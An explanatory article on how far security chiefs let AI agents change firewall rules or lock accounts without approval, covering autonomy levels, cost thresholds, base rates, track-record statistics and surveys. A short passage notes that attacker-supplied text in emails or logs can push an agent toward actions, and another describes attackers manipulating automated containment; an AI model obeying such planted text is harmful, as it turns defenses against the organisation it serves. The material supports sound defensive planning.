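# Why security chiefs hesitate to let AI change firewall rules and lock accounts without approval

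## What an AI system would be allowed to do to firewalls and accounts

Organisations use software to look for signs of attack on their computer networks, and people to decide how to respond. Language models now help by sorting alerts, collecting evidence and recommending a response. Most chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives responsible for an organisation's security, still want a person to approve the response before it changes a firewall or cuts off a user. A firewall is a device or program that allows or blocks network traffic according to a list of rules.

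Suppose a finance manager's account signs in at 3 a.m. from a country where she has never worked. A few minutes later, someone using the account sets up a rule that forwards supplier invoices to an outside address. An AI system reading the logs rates this as probable theft. It can disable the account now, or page a person and wait. Waiting would give a thief time to read her mail and redirect payments. But if the manager is abroad closing a deal and set up the forwarding herself, disabling the account cuts her off from her email and from the payment run she has to approve in the morning.

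The alert would go to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for attacks and responds to them. Software there gathers records of sign-ins, network traffic and device activity, and raises an alert when a pattern looks suspicious. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes four tiers of staff. Tier 1 analysts check whether an alert deserves attention and pass the serious ones to Tier 2, who investigate and contain the attack by blocking an address, isolating a device or disabling an account. Tier 3 looks for attackers the alerts missed, and Tier 4 handles policy and risk. Much of the delay comes before anyone makes a decision. Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the software firm Dariel, told IT-Online that an analyst can spend most of an hour gathering information first.

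### Playbooks and agents

Many SOCs have written their more common responses as playbooks, fixed sequences of steps that software runs when set conditions are met. A playbook for the finance manager's case might disable any account that signs in from a new country and creates a forwarding rule within ten minutes. It would disable hers even if she was travelling, because its author chose the response in advance. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. It could look up her calendar, find the trip, and end her sessions instead of disabling the account, but it could also misread the calendar.

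Automatic blocking is much older than language models. NIST (2007), the US standards institute, already described intrusion detection and prevention systems as essential to security in nearly every organisation. According to the 2012 draft of NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, prevention products could automatically end a user's session, block an account or an address, and reconfigure a firewall. When many of the vendors were still start-ups, the trade magazine Network Computing reported that some security staff were already wary of the automatic blocking mode, because a false positive (an alert about something harmless) would stop legitimate traffic.

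A CISO who lets an AI agent act is delegating judgement, whereas earlier automation only carried out choices people had already made in a playbook, which colleagues could read and test. An agent makes the choice on the spot, from whatever evidence it has collected. Some of that evidence may come from the attacker. Slankamenac warns that anyone who can get text in front of the agent, such as in an email or a log entry, can try to push it towards a particular action. Firewall makers met a simpler form of this problem with home devices that let programs ask for ports to be opened. NIST's 2009 *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* called letting untrusted applications alter a firewall's policy a significant security risk, and noted that most such devices came with the feature turned off.

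### Changes to a firewall

Many firewalls compare each connection with their rules in order and apply the first rule that matches. NIST recommends that they block any connection that no rule permits, a practice it calls deny by default. A wrong change can therefore block too much, which stops somebody's work and leads to a complaint, or allow too much, which nobody has a reason to report because everything still works.

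The mildest change is a temporary block, in which the system adds a rule that rejects traffic from one address for, say, an hour. A mistaken block cuts off everyone who uses that address, which may be a whole office, since many organisations put all their machines behind one public address. Staff complain within minutes, but customers may leave without complaining, so that only a dip in traffic shows the error. The block ends when the rule expires or an engineer deletes it. Network Computing's *NIP Attacks in the Bud* advised administrators to keep such blocks short, because client addresses are reassigned and a long block can affect a later, innocent user. It also advised against blocking an address on the basis of connectionless traffic, because a sender can forge the source address and cause the firewall to cut off a customer or supplier.

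A mistaken permission is harder to notice than a mistaken block. If the system opens a database to the internet by mistake, every application keeps working, so the first person to notice may be an auditor or an attacker, unless the organisation has followed NIST's advice and set up an immediate alert for every change to the rules. Removing the permission takes seconds, but it does not recover data leaked in the meantime.

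An edit can wrongly remove access and wrongly grant it at the same time. Changing a rule's source from one branch office to another cuts off the first office and gives access to the second. The first office will report the fault, but the second probably will not. To undo the edit, an engineer needs the rule's old wording, which the change log, rule comments and regular backups that NIST recommends can help recover.

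Reordering leaves the wording of every rule intact and can still change what the firewall does. Say rule 4 blocks a contractor's machine from the payroll server, and rule 9 lets all office traffic reach that server. If the system moves rule 9 above rule 4, the contractor gets in. Someone checking the rules one at a time would find nothing wrong, and only a saved copy shows the former order. The system could have an ordinary reason for the move, since NIST suggests placing the most frequently matched rules near the top to improve performance. (On firewalls that check all blocking rules first, the swap would have no effect.)

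The effects of removing a rule have the least predictable timing. If a firewall denies traffic by default, removing a rule that allows traffic stops whatever relied on it. A busy application fails at once, but one that runs only at the end of each quarter won't fail until then, when few people remember the change. If there are several firewalls between a user and a server, an administrator has to find each one and check its logs to trace the fault. Removing a rule that blocks traffic exposes whatever it protected without causing an outage. In either case, someone can restore the rule only if they have a copy or can work out what it was for, and NIST cautions that rulesets grow more complicated with age.

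### Changes to an account

Account actions work through the sign-in service. In Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service for organisations, a user who signs in receives two tokens. The access token is a digital pass that lasts an hour by default, and the refresh token is used to get the next pass.

Ending a user's sessions cancels the refresh token. A mistake is a nuisance because the user has to sign in again to every application on every device, according to Workato's *Microsoft Entra ID*, a manual for automation software. She notices when her current access tokens expire, and can fix the problem herself by signing in. But a thief who knows the password may be able to sign in again too. He may also keep his access for a while. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), guidance from the US cyber-security agency, says that administrators cannot revoke an access token and have to let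 it expire. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation can invalidate tokens in near real time in applications that support it, but Entra ID cannot directly revoke a session token that an application has issued itself. Even if an AI system acts instantly, the thief may stay inside some applications for nearly an hour, or longer.

A forced password reset shuts out someone who knows only the old password. The rightful user finds out at her next sign-in. She loses a few minutes if she has her phone, but otherwise she may have to wait for the help desk to open. Her old password can't be restored, so she needs a new one. For organisations that also run an on-premises directory, Microsoft recommends resetting the password twice in a row, because an attacker may hold a stored form of the old password and the change can take time to spread.

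To disable a person's account, an administrator clears a setting labelled "Account enabled" and then revokes the sessions, according to *Users Revoke Access* (2026), a log of changes to Microsoft's manual. A finance manager whose account is disabled loses email, files and every application that depends on the account, and with them the usual means of reporting a fault. If she is asleep when it happens, she finds out in the morning. Restoring the setting takes seconds once someone with the right role reviews the case, but applications that copy their user lists from Entra ID may take longer to update because the copying typically runs every 20 to 40 minutes. Some organisations also wipe the user's devices. Microsoft warns that a wipe permanently deletes the data on a device, so authority to disable an account should not include wiping devices.

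A service account belongs to a program, which uses it to reach a database, run a backup or send invoices. Disabling the account stops every program that shares it, and no user is logged in to report the failure. A website may fail within a minute, while a nightly backup may fail unnoticed until someone needs to restore data. Engineers can enable the account again, but they also have to rerun the missed jobs and check what broke in between. Resetting the password takes more work than it does for a person's account, because engineers must update each program that stores the old one.

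Locking an administrator's account by mistake may shut out the person who could correct it. Another administrator can reverse the lockout, or someone can use an emergency account, which organisations keep outside automatic controls for this purpose. If nobody else is on duty, the team may not discover the lockout until it needs that administrator, perhaps during a real attack. Microsoft requires a more powerful role for disabling administrators than for disabling ordinary users. An AI system would need that role to disable administrators, and anyone who took control of the system would have it too.

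### Levels of autonomy

In 2026 Lenny Zeltser, a security specialist, published the Security Autonomy Matrix, a table in which an organisation records how much authority it has given its AI systems, who is accountable for that authority and when it expires. His summary for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, lists five levels of autonomy, as do Mohsin and colleagues. Both schemes adapt the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

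| Level | Zeltser | Mohsin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual: a person does all the work | Manual operations: analysts handle every alert and response |
| 1 | Advisory: the AI recommends, a person carries out the action | AI-assisted: the AI ranks alerts and suggests actions, analysts decide |
| 2 | Supervised: the AI performs each action after a person approves it | Semi-autonomous: software runs routine steps, an analyst approves critical ones |
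| 3 | Conditional: the AI acts within set limits, a person handles exceptions | Conditionally autonomous: the AI performs defined tasks, analysts supervise and step in for unusual cases |
| 4 | Independent: the AI acts, a person audits afterwards | Fully autonomous: the AI runs the whole response, analysts audit and set policy |

At the Advisory level, the finance manager's case waits in a queue with a recommendation attached. At Supervised, the analyst on call gets a request to approve disabling the account. At Conditional, the system disables the account at once if the case falls within limits someone set beforehand. Zeltser calls the step from Supervised to Conditional the biggest jump in authority, because Conditional is the first level where the AI acts without a person approving each action. Most CISOs have not taken that step for firewalls and accounts.

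The two scales define level 2 differently, which matters when a vendor quotes a number. On Zeltser's scale, a person approves every action at that level. In Mohsin and colleagues' example, software starts isolating infected devices by itself and waits for confirmation only before it touches critical servers or privileged accounts. A product at their level 2 might therefore isolate an ordinary laptop without approval.

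They also set the level differently. Mohsin and colleagues compute a score for each task, A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T), where C is the task's complexity, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the system, each between 0 and 1, and the two λs are weights. Trust rises with how well the system explains itself and how well it has performed, and falls with uncertainty. Giving a system more freedom as its record improves is sensible, but the formula lets trust cancel risk. With weights of 0.5, the highest possible complexity and risk, and trust of 0.9, the score is 0.9, which is in their fully autonomous band. A CISO might trust a system that far and still want a person to approve the removal of a rule on the main firewall, because a rare mistake would do just as much damage. The formula also has no separate term for whether anyone can undo the action. Their worked examples are more cautious than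 the formula, and at level 1 they require explicit approval from a Tier 2 analyst for an account lockdown.

### Why disabling an account is a "write" and removing a rule a "delete"

Zeltser sorts an agent's actions into five classes: read, write, send, spend and delete. Each class gets its own level of autonomy, so an agent may read logs freely but still need approval for everything it deletes. An action counts as a write rather than a delete only if the agent can reverse every change in the same system, using the authority it already has and no saved copy.

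Disabling an account changes a setting, and the agent can change it back. Removing a firewall rule destroys its contents, which can be recovered only from a backup or by rebuilding the rule. Removal still counts as a delete when backups exist, because someone had to make them ahead of time and they may be missing or out of date. Zeltser argues that if a safeguard could turn a delete into a write, any team could relabel a dangerous action by adding a recovery tool. A team can instead change the action itself. In one of his sample entries, the agent switches off rules that have gone unused for 90 days, which is a write, and an engineer approves each permanent removal.

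The distinction is useful, and coarser schemes lose it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, for example, groups creating, modifying and deleting data under writing. But an action's class is a poor guide to the harm it can do. Applied strictly, Zeltser's test would make a forced password reset a delete, since nobody can restore the old password, while disabling the account that runs a company's payroll would be a write. He therefore also asks how much damage a wrong action could do (its blast radius) and whether someone can reverse it faster than the damage spreads. Disabling the finance manager's account passes if a help desk can restore it within minutes at any hour, but fails if the help desk is closed and the payment deadline is at seven. Slankamenac would be stricter, narrowing an AI system's authority whenever an action changes who has access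 to what, even if someone can undo it.

Whichever rule an organisation adopts, he would build it into the agent's permissions. He thinks a prompt instruction not to disable privileged accounts without approval will probably work, but where the limit really matters, the agent should be unable to do so without the approval step.

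## How certain a system must be before it acts, and how many trials would show it

Three quantities determine whether an AI system should disable the finance manager's account at once or page someone first. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, given the system's findings. Let L be the expected extra damage from waiting for approval if the attack is real. Let C be the harm from acting on an innocent target, including lost work, late payments and the help desk's time.

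If the system acts at once, it does harm only when the target is innocent, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If it waits, the organisation loses only when the attack is real, so the expected cost is pL. Acting at once is cheaper when pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C/(C + L)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to L. A CISO who can't put a price on either may still be able to say that a wrong lockout would be ten times worse than the delay, which sets the threshold at 10/11, or about 91%.

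Some invented figures show how widely thresholds can differ. Suppose mistakenly locking out an ordinary employee costs $500, and leaving a thief in the account until someone approves the lockout costs $50,000. The threshold is then 500/50,500, or about 1%. For a service account that makes a company's payments, suppose a wrong lockout costs $2 million and the delay costs $200,000. The threshold is then about 91%.

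If the system estimates p at 50% in both cases, acting on the employee's account costs $250 on average and waiting costs $25,000. For the payment service, acting costs $1 million on average and waiting costs $100,000. The system should therefore lock the employee's account but ask for approval before locking the payment service's. A CISO who allows automatic action on one and forbids it on the other is being consistent, because whether a product is accurate enough to act alone depends on which accounts it acts on.

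The threshold also depends on the action. Ending the finance manager's sessions might cost only $10 if she is innocent, but it may not keep a thief out, so acting quickly prevents less damage and L is smaller too. If L falls to $20,000, the threshold is 0.05%, so the milder action is still much easier to justify.

This derivation assumes that the approver is always right, which is too generous. If a tired analyst would have approved half of the wrong lockouts, waiting avoids only half of C, and the payment service's threshold drops from 91% to 83%. An analyst who rejects real attacks makes L larger, which also lowers the threshold. However, a lockout alerts an intruder, which matters if he holds other accounts. On balance, the simple rule probably favours the approval step slightly.

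The person who decides may also use a different C from the organisation's. *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks*, an article in CRN, a trade magazine for technology resellers, quotes Paul Nguyen, who runs the identity security start-up Permiso: "you take down the CEO's email, you're worried about getting fired". Everyone hears about it when the chief executive is wrongly locked out, but preventing a theft with a quick lockout earns little credit because the theft never happened. Nguyen sells security products and wants security teams to have more freedom to act, but the incentive he describes doesn't depend on that.

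### How attack speed changes the cost of waiting

L depends on what an attacker can do while the request waits for approval. The most widely quoted measure is breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first system accessed to another. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions at 98 minutes in 2021, 84 in 2022, 62 in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025. The fastest breakout in 2025 took 27 seconds. The company describes the change from 2024 to 2025 as a 65% increase in speed, which means a 40% fall in time. CrowdStrike sells software and monitoring that respond to intrusions, and the figures come from its own observations, so they may not represent attacks in general.

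Breakout time can make account theft look slower than it is. Someone who takes over a single sign-on account, which opens many applications at once, can copy files without moving to a second machine. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, published in August 2026, describes a criminal group the company calls Snarky Spider that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

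The same report describes a more successful defence, which gives an idea of how long each step takes. In February 2026 a group called Cordial Spider telephoned an employee and lured him to a fake sign-in page. Within a minute it had signed in as him, and by the fourth minute it had registered its own device to pass the second sign-in check. The new device prompted CrowdStrike's threat hunters to investigate. They notified the customer at minute 10, and the customer removed the device at minute 16 and ended the sessions at minute 19. By CrowdStrike's account, nobody stole any data. Of the 15 minutes between the first alert and the end of the last session, nine passed after the hunters had reached their conclusion. If the group had moved as fast as Snarky Spider, it would have started stealing data before the customer heard of the intrusion.

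To estimate L from such timings, suppose the system is ready to act T minutes after the break-in and a person needs another w minutes to approve. If most of the damage happens at one moment, such as the move to a second machine, waiting matters only when that moment falls between T and T + w. If T is 4 minutes and w is 15, only a system that acts alone can stop an attacker who breaks out at minute 10. L is close to zero for an attacker who breaks out at minute 29, who would be stopped even with the wait for approval, and for one who breaks out after 27 seconds, before the system is ready. Faster attacks therefore raise L up to a point and then lower it. The 27-second record is a weak argument for removing the approval step unless the system can also detect the attack and decide within half a minute. The 29-minute average is a better argument for any organisation whose approvals take an hour.

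In other attacks the damage builds up steadily. CrowdStrike describes a group that talked an employee of a US law firm into giving it remote access to his workstation. Less than three minutes in, the firewall blocked the group's first attempt to send files out. The group switched to Google Drive, began copying files in the fifth minute and continued for more than 80 minutes. In such attacks L is roughly the damage per minute multiplied by w, and even a late lockout prevents some of the damage.

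The wait for approval also varies through the day. An analyst at her desk may approve the finance manager's lockout in two minutes, while one asleep at 3 a.m. may take forty. L is therefore larger at night, which seems to favour automatic action, but C is also larger if the help desk is closed, because a mistaken lockout lasts until morning. A CISO would have to estimate both before setting a different rule for the night.

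Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute claims a much larger speed difference, with AI-driven attacks running 47 times faster than human ones, but this figure is best left out of the calculation because its origin is unclear. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Lee compares research and product tests with a human benchmark of 60 to 79 minutes, gets a range of 120 to 158 times, and writes that SANS halved it to be conservative. Half of that range is 60 to 79 times, not 47.

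### Why most alarms can be false even when the detector is good

The break-even rule depends on p, the chance that a given alarm is real. Vendors more often quote the share of attacks a detector catches, which can be vastly different from p when attacks are rare.

Suppose an organisation has 100,000 accounts and attackers control 10 of them. A detector that catches 99% of the compromised accounts and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the innocent ones will flag about 10 compromised accounts and about 100 innocent ones. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is about 9%. To reach 99% precision, it could raise only one false alarm for every 99 correct ones, which means a false-alarm rate of about one in a million innocent accounts.

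People tend to guess much higher than 9% because they overlook how few accounts were compromised to begin with, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, set out the problem for computer security in 2000, using Bayes' theorem. Write I for an intrusion and A for an alarm:

P(I|A) = P(I)P(A|I) / [P(I)P(A|I) + P(not I)P(A|not I)]

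P(I|A) is the precision, P(A|I) the detection rate and P(A|not I) the false-alarm rate. He imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users, 100,000 events a day and two intrusions, each affecting one event. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, a detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of 66%, and one that caught 70% would have a precision of 58%. If the false-alarm rate rose to one in 1,000, precision would fall to about 2% even for the detector that caught every intrusion. In this example, precision depended much more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate.

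Axelsson admitted that his base rate was a subjective guess, but monitoring on a far larger scale gives a ratio of a similar order. CrowdStrike counts 14 million leads a day that might point to an attack and sends customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads. Axelsson assumed one intrusion for every 50,000 events. The comparison is loose, since several leads can belong to one attack and some notifications may prove harmless, but it suggests that his guess was not wildly pessimistic.

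Whether 9% precision is good enough depends on the account. It is well above the 1% threshold for an ordinary employee. If every account belonged to an ordinary employee, the system would prevent about $495,000 of damage and cause about $50,000 of disruption by locking out 100 innocent people. But 9% is far below the 91% threshold for the payment service, which would require a false-alarm rate about a hundred times lower. Even for ordinary employees, a CISO should be suspicious of the inputs, because a hundred wrong lockouts in a morning would overwhelm the help desk, and the last person in the queue would lose far more than the assumed $500.

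Low precision also makes human approval less reliable. Axelsson looked for research on how many false alarms people tolerate and found no experiments in intrusion detection, only studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants. From these he judged that most operators would lose faith in a system well before half its alarms were false. An analyst who sees ten false requests for every real one may start rejecting them all, or approving them all to clear the queue. The base-rate problem is therefore a reason to improve the evidence before either a machine or a person acts.

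An AI agent could help by collecting that evidence. In the example, the odds that an attack is real are about 1 to 10 after the first alarm. Suppose the agent then finds that someone has registered a phone emulator (software that imitates a phone) for the second sign-in check. If this happens in half of real takeovers but only one in 2,000 false alarms, the finding multiplies the odds by 1,000, to about 99 to 1, and precision among such cases is 99%.

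The multiplication is valid only if the second finding is independent of what triggered the first alarm. In the finance manager's case, the strange country and the strange hour are almost the same evidence, since a single business trip would explain both. A system that counts them separately will calculate far too high a probability of an attack. The forwarding rule is better evidence, because most travellers don't create one.

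A high average can hide doubtful cases too. Microsoft claims 99% precision for its automated containment. A system could reach that average by being always right in 95% of its actions and right only 80% of the time in the other 5%. That 5% would fall below the payment service's threshold even though the average was well above it. A CISO needs to know how often the system is right at a given level of reported confidence, for the kind of account in question.

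### How many clean actions it takes

Suppose a system has acted n times and nobody has found a mistake. Let q be its true error rate, the share of its actions that hit an innocent target. (The false-alarm rate is instead a share of all innocent accounts.) If the actions are independent, the chance of n clean ones in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n. A system with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of such a clean record.

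Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it, for n above 30, to surgeons who reported series of operations without a death or complication. They warned that a complication that has not happened in a series may still happen later.

About 300 clean actions therefore support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. An organisation that locks 20 accounts a week would need 15 weeks to support the 1% claim and almost three years to support the 0.1% claim. With one error, the upper bound on the error rate is about 4.7 divided by the number of actions, so the 1% claim takes about 470 actions, or 24 weeks.

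The two rules can be combined. Acting at once breaks even when the error rate is L/(C + L), so a system needs about 3(1 + C/L) actions without an error to show that it is good enough. All the costs in this table are invented.

| Target | C | L | Threshold for p | Clean actions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employee's account | $500 | $50,000 | 1% | 1 |
| Payment service account | $2 million | $200,000 | 91% | about 33 |
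| Rule on a retailer's main firewall | $20 million | $200,000 | 99% | about 300 |
| Rule on a bank's main firewall | $200 million | $200,000 | 99.9% | about 3,000 |

(The first row comes from the exact formula, because the rule of three is a poor approximation for so few actions.)

The 33 actions needed for a payment service have to be on payment service accounts or very similar ones. A company that suspects such an account twice a year would need more than 16 years to collect them. Ordinary accounts supply evidence much faster, but it does not transfer well, because payment service accounts are used by programs, which have no travel plans or usual working hours for the system to check. The targets that need the longest record tend to be those a system acts on least often. A vendor could pool actions from thousands of customers, which would help to the extent that their systems are similar.

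There is a case for being less strict. An error rate of 0.23% would give 300 clean actions about half the time, so the 1% bound is several times higher than a middling estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such bounds, and that mixing them with other estimates can make comparisons incoherent. The break-even rule is about average costs, so a CISO who adds a safety margin to C and then insists on a 95% bound has been cautious twice. She may want that for a bank's firewall, but it should be a deliberate choice.

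### Where the calculations fail

The rule of three requires independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook. Automated lockouts can violate the requirements of independence and constant probability. The break-even rule also has problems.

Errors are correlated when one cause produces many of them together. Suppose a company switches remote-access software suppliers over a weekend. On Monday morning, 4,000 employees appear to sign in from another country, and the system disables all their accounts. The cost is far more than 4,000 times $500, because the staff who would fix the problem can't sign in either.

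Correlation also makes a clean record less informative. If 200 of a system's 300 correct lockouts came from a single phishing campaign, those 200 are closer to one success than to 200. The rate of failures like the Monday lockout is better measured over time than per action. After almost three years without one, by the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as about one a year. A CISO can reduce this risk without knowing the rate by letting the system disable up to, for example, five accounts an hour and requiring approval for any more.

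CrowdStrike's published figures are in minutes, but the break-even rule requires costs in money, and few organisations have measured what a minute of an attacker's access or an hour of a payment outage costs them. If locking out the ordinary employee costs between $50 and $5,000, the certainty threshold stays between 0.1% and 9%, and the decision will often be the same. If locking out the payment service costs between $200,000 and $20 million, the threshold ranges from 50% to 99%. A rough estimate may therefore be enough to justify removing the approval step for ordinary accounts, but it isn't enough to decide whether to remove it for critical ones.

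A record with no reported errors is weak evidence unless someone searched thoroughly for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" in a drug trial to ask how carefully anyone looked, at how many patients and for how long. Wrong lockouts of service accounts are especially easy to miss. If an organisation discovers only half of its wrong lockouts, 300 actions with no known errors support an upper bound of 2% on the error rate instead of 1%.

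If a vendor replaces the product's language model every six months, then at 20 lockouts a week each version performs only about 520. Even a perfect record would show only that the version's error rate is probably below about 0.6%, and the count starts again with the next version. Carrying the old record over means assuming that the new model makes no new kinds of mistake, which is what the trial was meant to test.

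The organisation changes as well. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), an earlier version of his paper, Axelsson warned that detection rules could start raising false alarms on harmless activity that their writers had not foreseen. He noted that researchers in the late 1980s had suggested detectors might one day be trustworthy enough to respond unsupervised, though they thought this would take much more work. He added that much of that work still remained a decade later.

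**Attackers choose the inputs.** They study detectors and can push the error rate in either direction, for example by making an attack look innocent. Cordial Spider signed in through a home internet connection that matched its victim's location, so a check for unfamiliar countries would have missed it. Axelsson noted that an intruder might gradually teach a self-learning detector to treat his activity as normal.

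An attacker can also make innocent people look guilty. If he knows what triggers a lockout, he could imitate it on the accounts of the administrators who would otherwise stop him. C is then what he is trying to inflict. Researchers have tested this kind of manipulation against automated containment. The system's past precision gives little protection, because it was measured on cases the attacker did not choose. Human approval is vulnerable too, since an intruder can set off false alarms until the analyst stops reading them. Axelsson traced a version of this trick to a 1948 source on burglar alarms. Burglars did better to tackle the alarms during working hours, when the guards were used to hearing them go off.

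## What security leaders say in surveys and interviews

By the break-even rule, a sensible CISO would let an AI system act alone on some accounts and firewalls and keep the approval step for others. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 find roughly that mixture, but the share of respondents who accept AI acting alone ranges from 13% to 69%, partly because the surveys asked different people about different actions.

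Most of the survey sponsors would profit if security teams trusted AI more. Arctic Wolf (2026) sells security monitoring that combines AI with human analysts. Darktrace, which published *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), makes software that can respond to attacks by itself. Kai, whose survey SecurityInfoWatch reported, has just released a feature that fixes some security weaknesses automatically. Strike48 sells AI agents, and its *Agentic Security Survey* (2026) ends by recommending them. The SANS Institute, whose 2026 survey is the subject of Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*, sells training. The only university survey is Falowo and Bou Abdo's *Empirical Study on Automation, AI Trust, and Framework Readiness* (2025).

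| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Wolf, published July 2026 | 1,350 security and IT decision-makers in 18 countries | Trust AI with narrow actions, such as blocking malicious addresses at a firewall | 53% |
| Darktrace, 2026 | More than 1,500 IT security leaders in 14 countries | AI in their SOC can act independently, including some remediation | 14% |
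| Kai, June 2026 | 500 CISOs at companies with revenue of at least $500 million | Allow some automated remediation without approval | 32% |
| Strike48, published May 2026 | 100 security leaders | Are ready to automate first-line SOC work fully | 22% |
| SANS, 2026 | 536 practitioners, plus 57 executives | Practitioners who saw significant AI shortcomings in detection and response | 63% |
| Falowo and Bou Abdo, September to October 2025 | 194 US security professionals | Trust AI decisions without human intervention in high-stakes incidents | 13% |

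### How many already let AI act alone

Darktrace asked most directly about current practice. When asked how autonomous the AI in their SOC is, 14% of respondents chose "high", meaning it can act independently and take some remediation actions. Another 70% chose "medium", meaning it acts with human approval, and 13% said it only recommends actions. Most of these SOCs are at Supervised on Zeltser's scale. Darktrace also writes that 86% do not allow AI to take even small remediation actions without oversight, but this figure appears to count everyone outside the 14%, including the 1% who weren't sure.

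Each respondent had to describe a whole SOC with one answer. A team that lets AI block addresses without approval, but requires approval before it locks an account, could have picked either high or medium. A team that lets AI lock accounts without approval should have picked high, so probably no more than 14% do.

Kai's 32% is more than twice as high, but it is weak evidence about permission to lock accounts because it concerns vulnerability management, the work of finding and fixing weaknesses before an attacker uses them. A fix might be a software update or a corrected setting. SecurityInfoWatch describes the 32% as organisations that permit automated remediation, and THE Journal's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* adds that they do so without human approval. Waiting an hour for approval also makes little difference in the 60% of organisations where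 a critical vulnerability takes more than a week to fix, whereas an account thief may need only minutes.

Many more organisations use AI agents than let them act alone. In Falowo and Bou Abdo's survey, 84% of respondents were integrating agents into their incident response, but only 13% trusted AI alone when the stakes were high. In Strike48's survey, 36% had agents in production for at least one use, which could be as simple as summarising alerts.

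### Which actions they would hand over

In an Arctic Wolf survey, 53% of respondents trusted AI to block malicious addresses or domains, just over 40% trusted it to patch known vulnerabilities automatically, and just under 30% trusted it to dismiss alerts it classified as harmless, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Cyber Leaders Wary of Giving Agentic AI Too Much Authority* (2026).

Dismissing an alert changes nothing on the network, so it seems odd that it comes last. One explanation is that nobody has a reason to complain when an alert is wrongly dismissed or a firewall rule mistakenly allows traffic. If so, leaders worry about whether they would notice a mistake as well as how much disruption it would cause.

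Yet at least one security chief would start by letting AI close some alerts on its own. Asplund interviewed the CISO of an unnamed Fortune 500 company for the research firm Sacra in *CISO at F500 Company on automating security operations with AI agents*. The CISO's team had built agents on its existing tools, using OpenAI's models, to pick out duplicate alerts and false positives based on past cases. Analysts still made the final decision on every closure and recommended action. Asked what an agent might do alone within a year, the CISO named closing duplicates and false positives.

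Closing a duplicate alert is the safer of the two tasks, because the original stays open and someone will still look at it. The CISO wants to keep human oversight "until we have more historical data and confidence in the system", and both tasks produce that data quickly. A busy SOC may close 300 alerts in a few days, whereas 300 lockouts can take months to accumulate. A CISO who waits for a track record before letting AI act without approval will therefore tend to automate the most frequent actions first, whether or not they are the least harmful.

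The interview also helps explain why 84% of leaders in Strike48's survey agreed that agents should be doing first-line SOC work, but only 22% were ready to automate it fully. A leader can consistently want agents to do the work and analysts to check it, as the Fortune 500 CISO does, so the difference may not be the gap between belief and deployment that Strike48 takes it to be. The survey also covered only 100 leaders. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error on the 22% would be about eight percentage points either way.

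In Falowo and Bou Abdo's survey, 37% of respondents said they would support a move toward autonomous triage and containment without analyst oversight, while 13% trusted AI alone in high-stakes incidents. The break-even rule would predict this gap, since containment includes isolating an ordinary laptop. But only 17% believed that the benefits of AI-driven automation outweigh the risks of false positives and negatives, so at least 20% of the sample supported autonomous containment without believing that it was worth the errors. Some may have supported it as a future direction but not for use today, and a yes-or-no question can't distinguish the two.

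### The reasons they give

Security leaders' most common worry about AI acting alone is that it will make wrong decisions. Strike48 found that 71% of leaders feared an agent would do something unintended or harmful, 69% feared hallucinations and wrong answers, and 57% feared it would act on incomplete or incorrect data. In Kai's survey, 52% of CISOs named lack of trust in automated decisions as the biggest obstacle to more automation, while 21% named budgets.

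In the SANS survey, the share of practitioners who reported significant shortcomings in AI rose from 45% in 2025 to 63% in 2026, and two-thirds said that AI guidance had misled them at least once in the past year. One respondent's team treats its AI "as a digital intern". Part of the rise may have come from more people using AI and so having the chance to see it fail. The share actively using it in their security strategy grew from 50% to 78% over the same period. The two-thirds figure doesn't show how often AI is wrong, because an analyst who got one bad answer in 2,000 counts the same as one who got a bad answer every week. Organisations track savings more often than the share of real threats their AI catches, according to Journal of Accountancy, so many of them may not know their own error rate.

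The Fortune 500 CISO ranked incorrect decisions, both false positives and false negatives, as the most serious failure. The CISO was not worried about downtime, because the agents work inside the security team under tight restrictions. That ranking probably depends on what the agents can do now. An agent that is only allowed to recommend closing an alert can't cause an outage, but a wrong decision by an agent that can change the main firewall may cause one.

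An agent can correctly identify an attack and still choose a harmful response because it lacks business context. Priyesh Bansal, who leads identity and security products at the chip company Cerebras, told SC Media (2026) that even when an agent recommends a sound fix, the organisation often can't apply it immediately. The engineers who run a live system usually have to work out first what depends on it and in what order to proceed, or the fix can cause more disruption than the original problem. Bansal was speaking from experience and gave no count of such cases.

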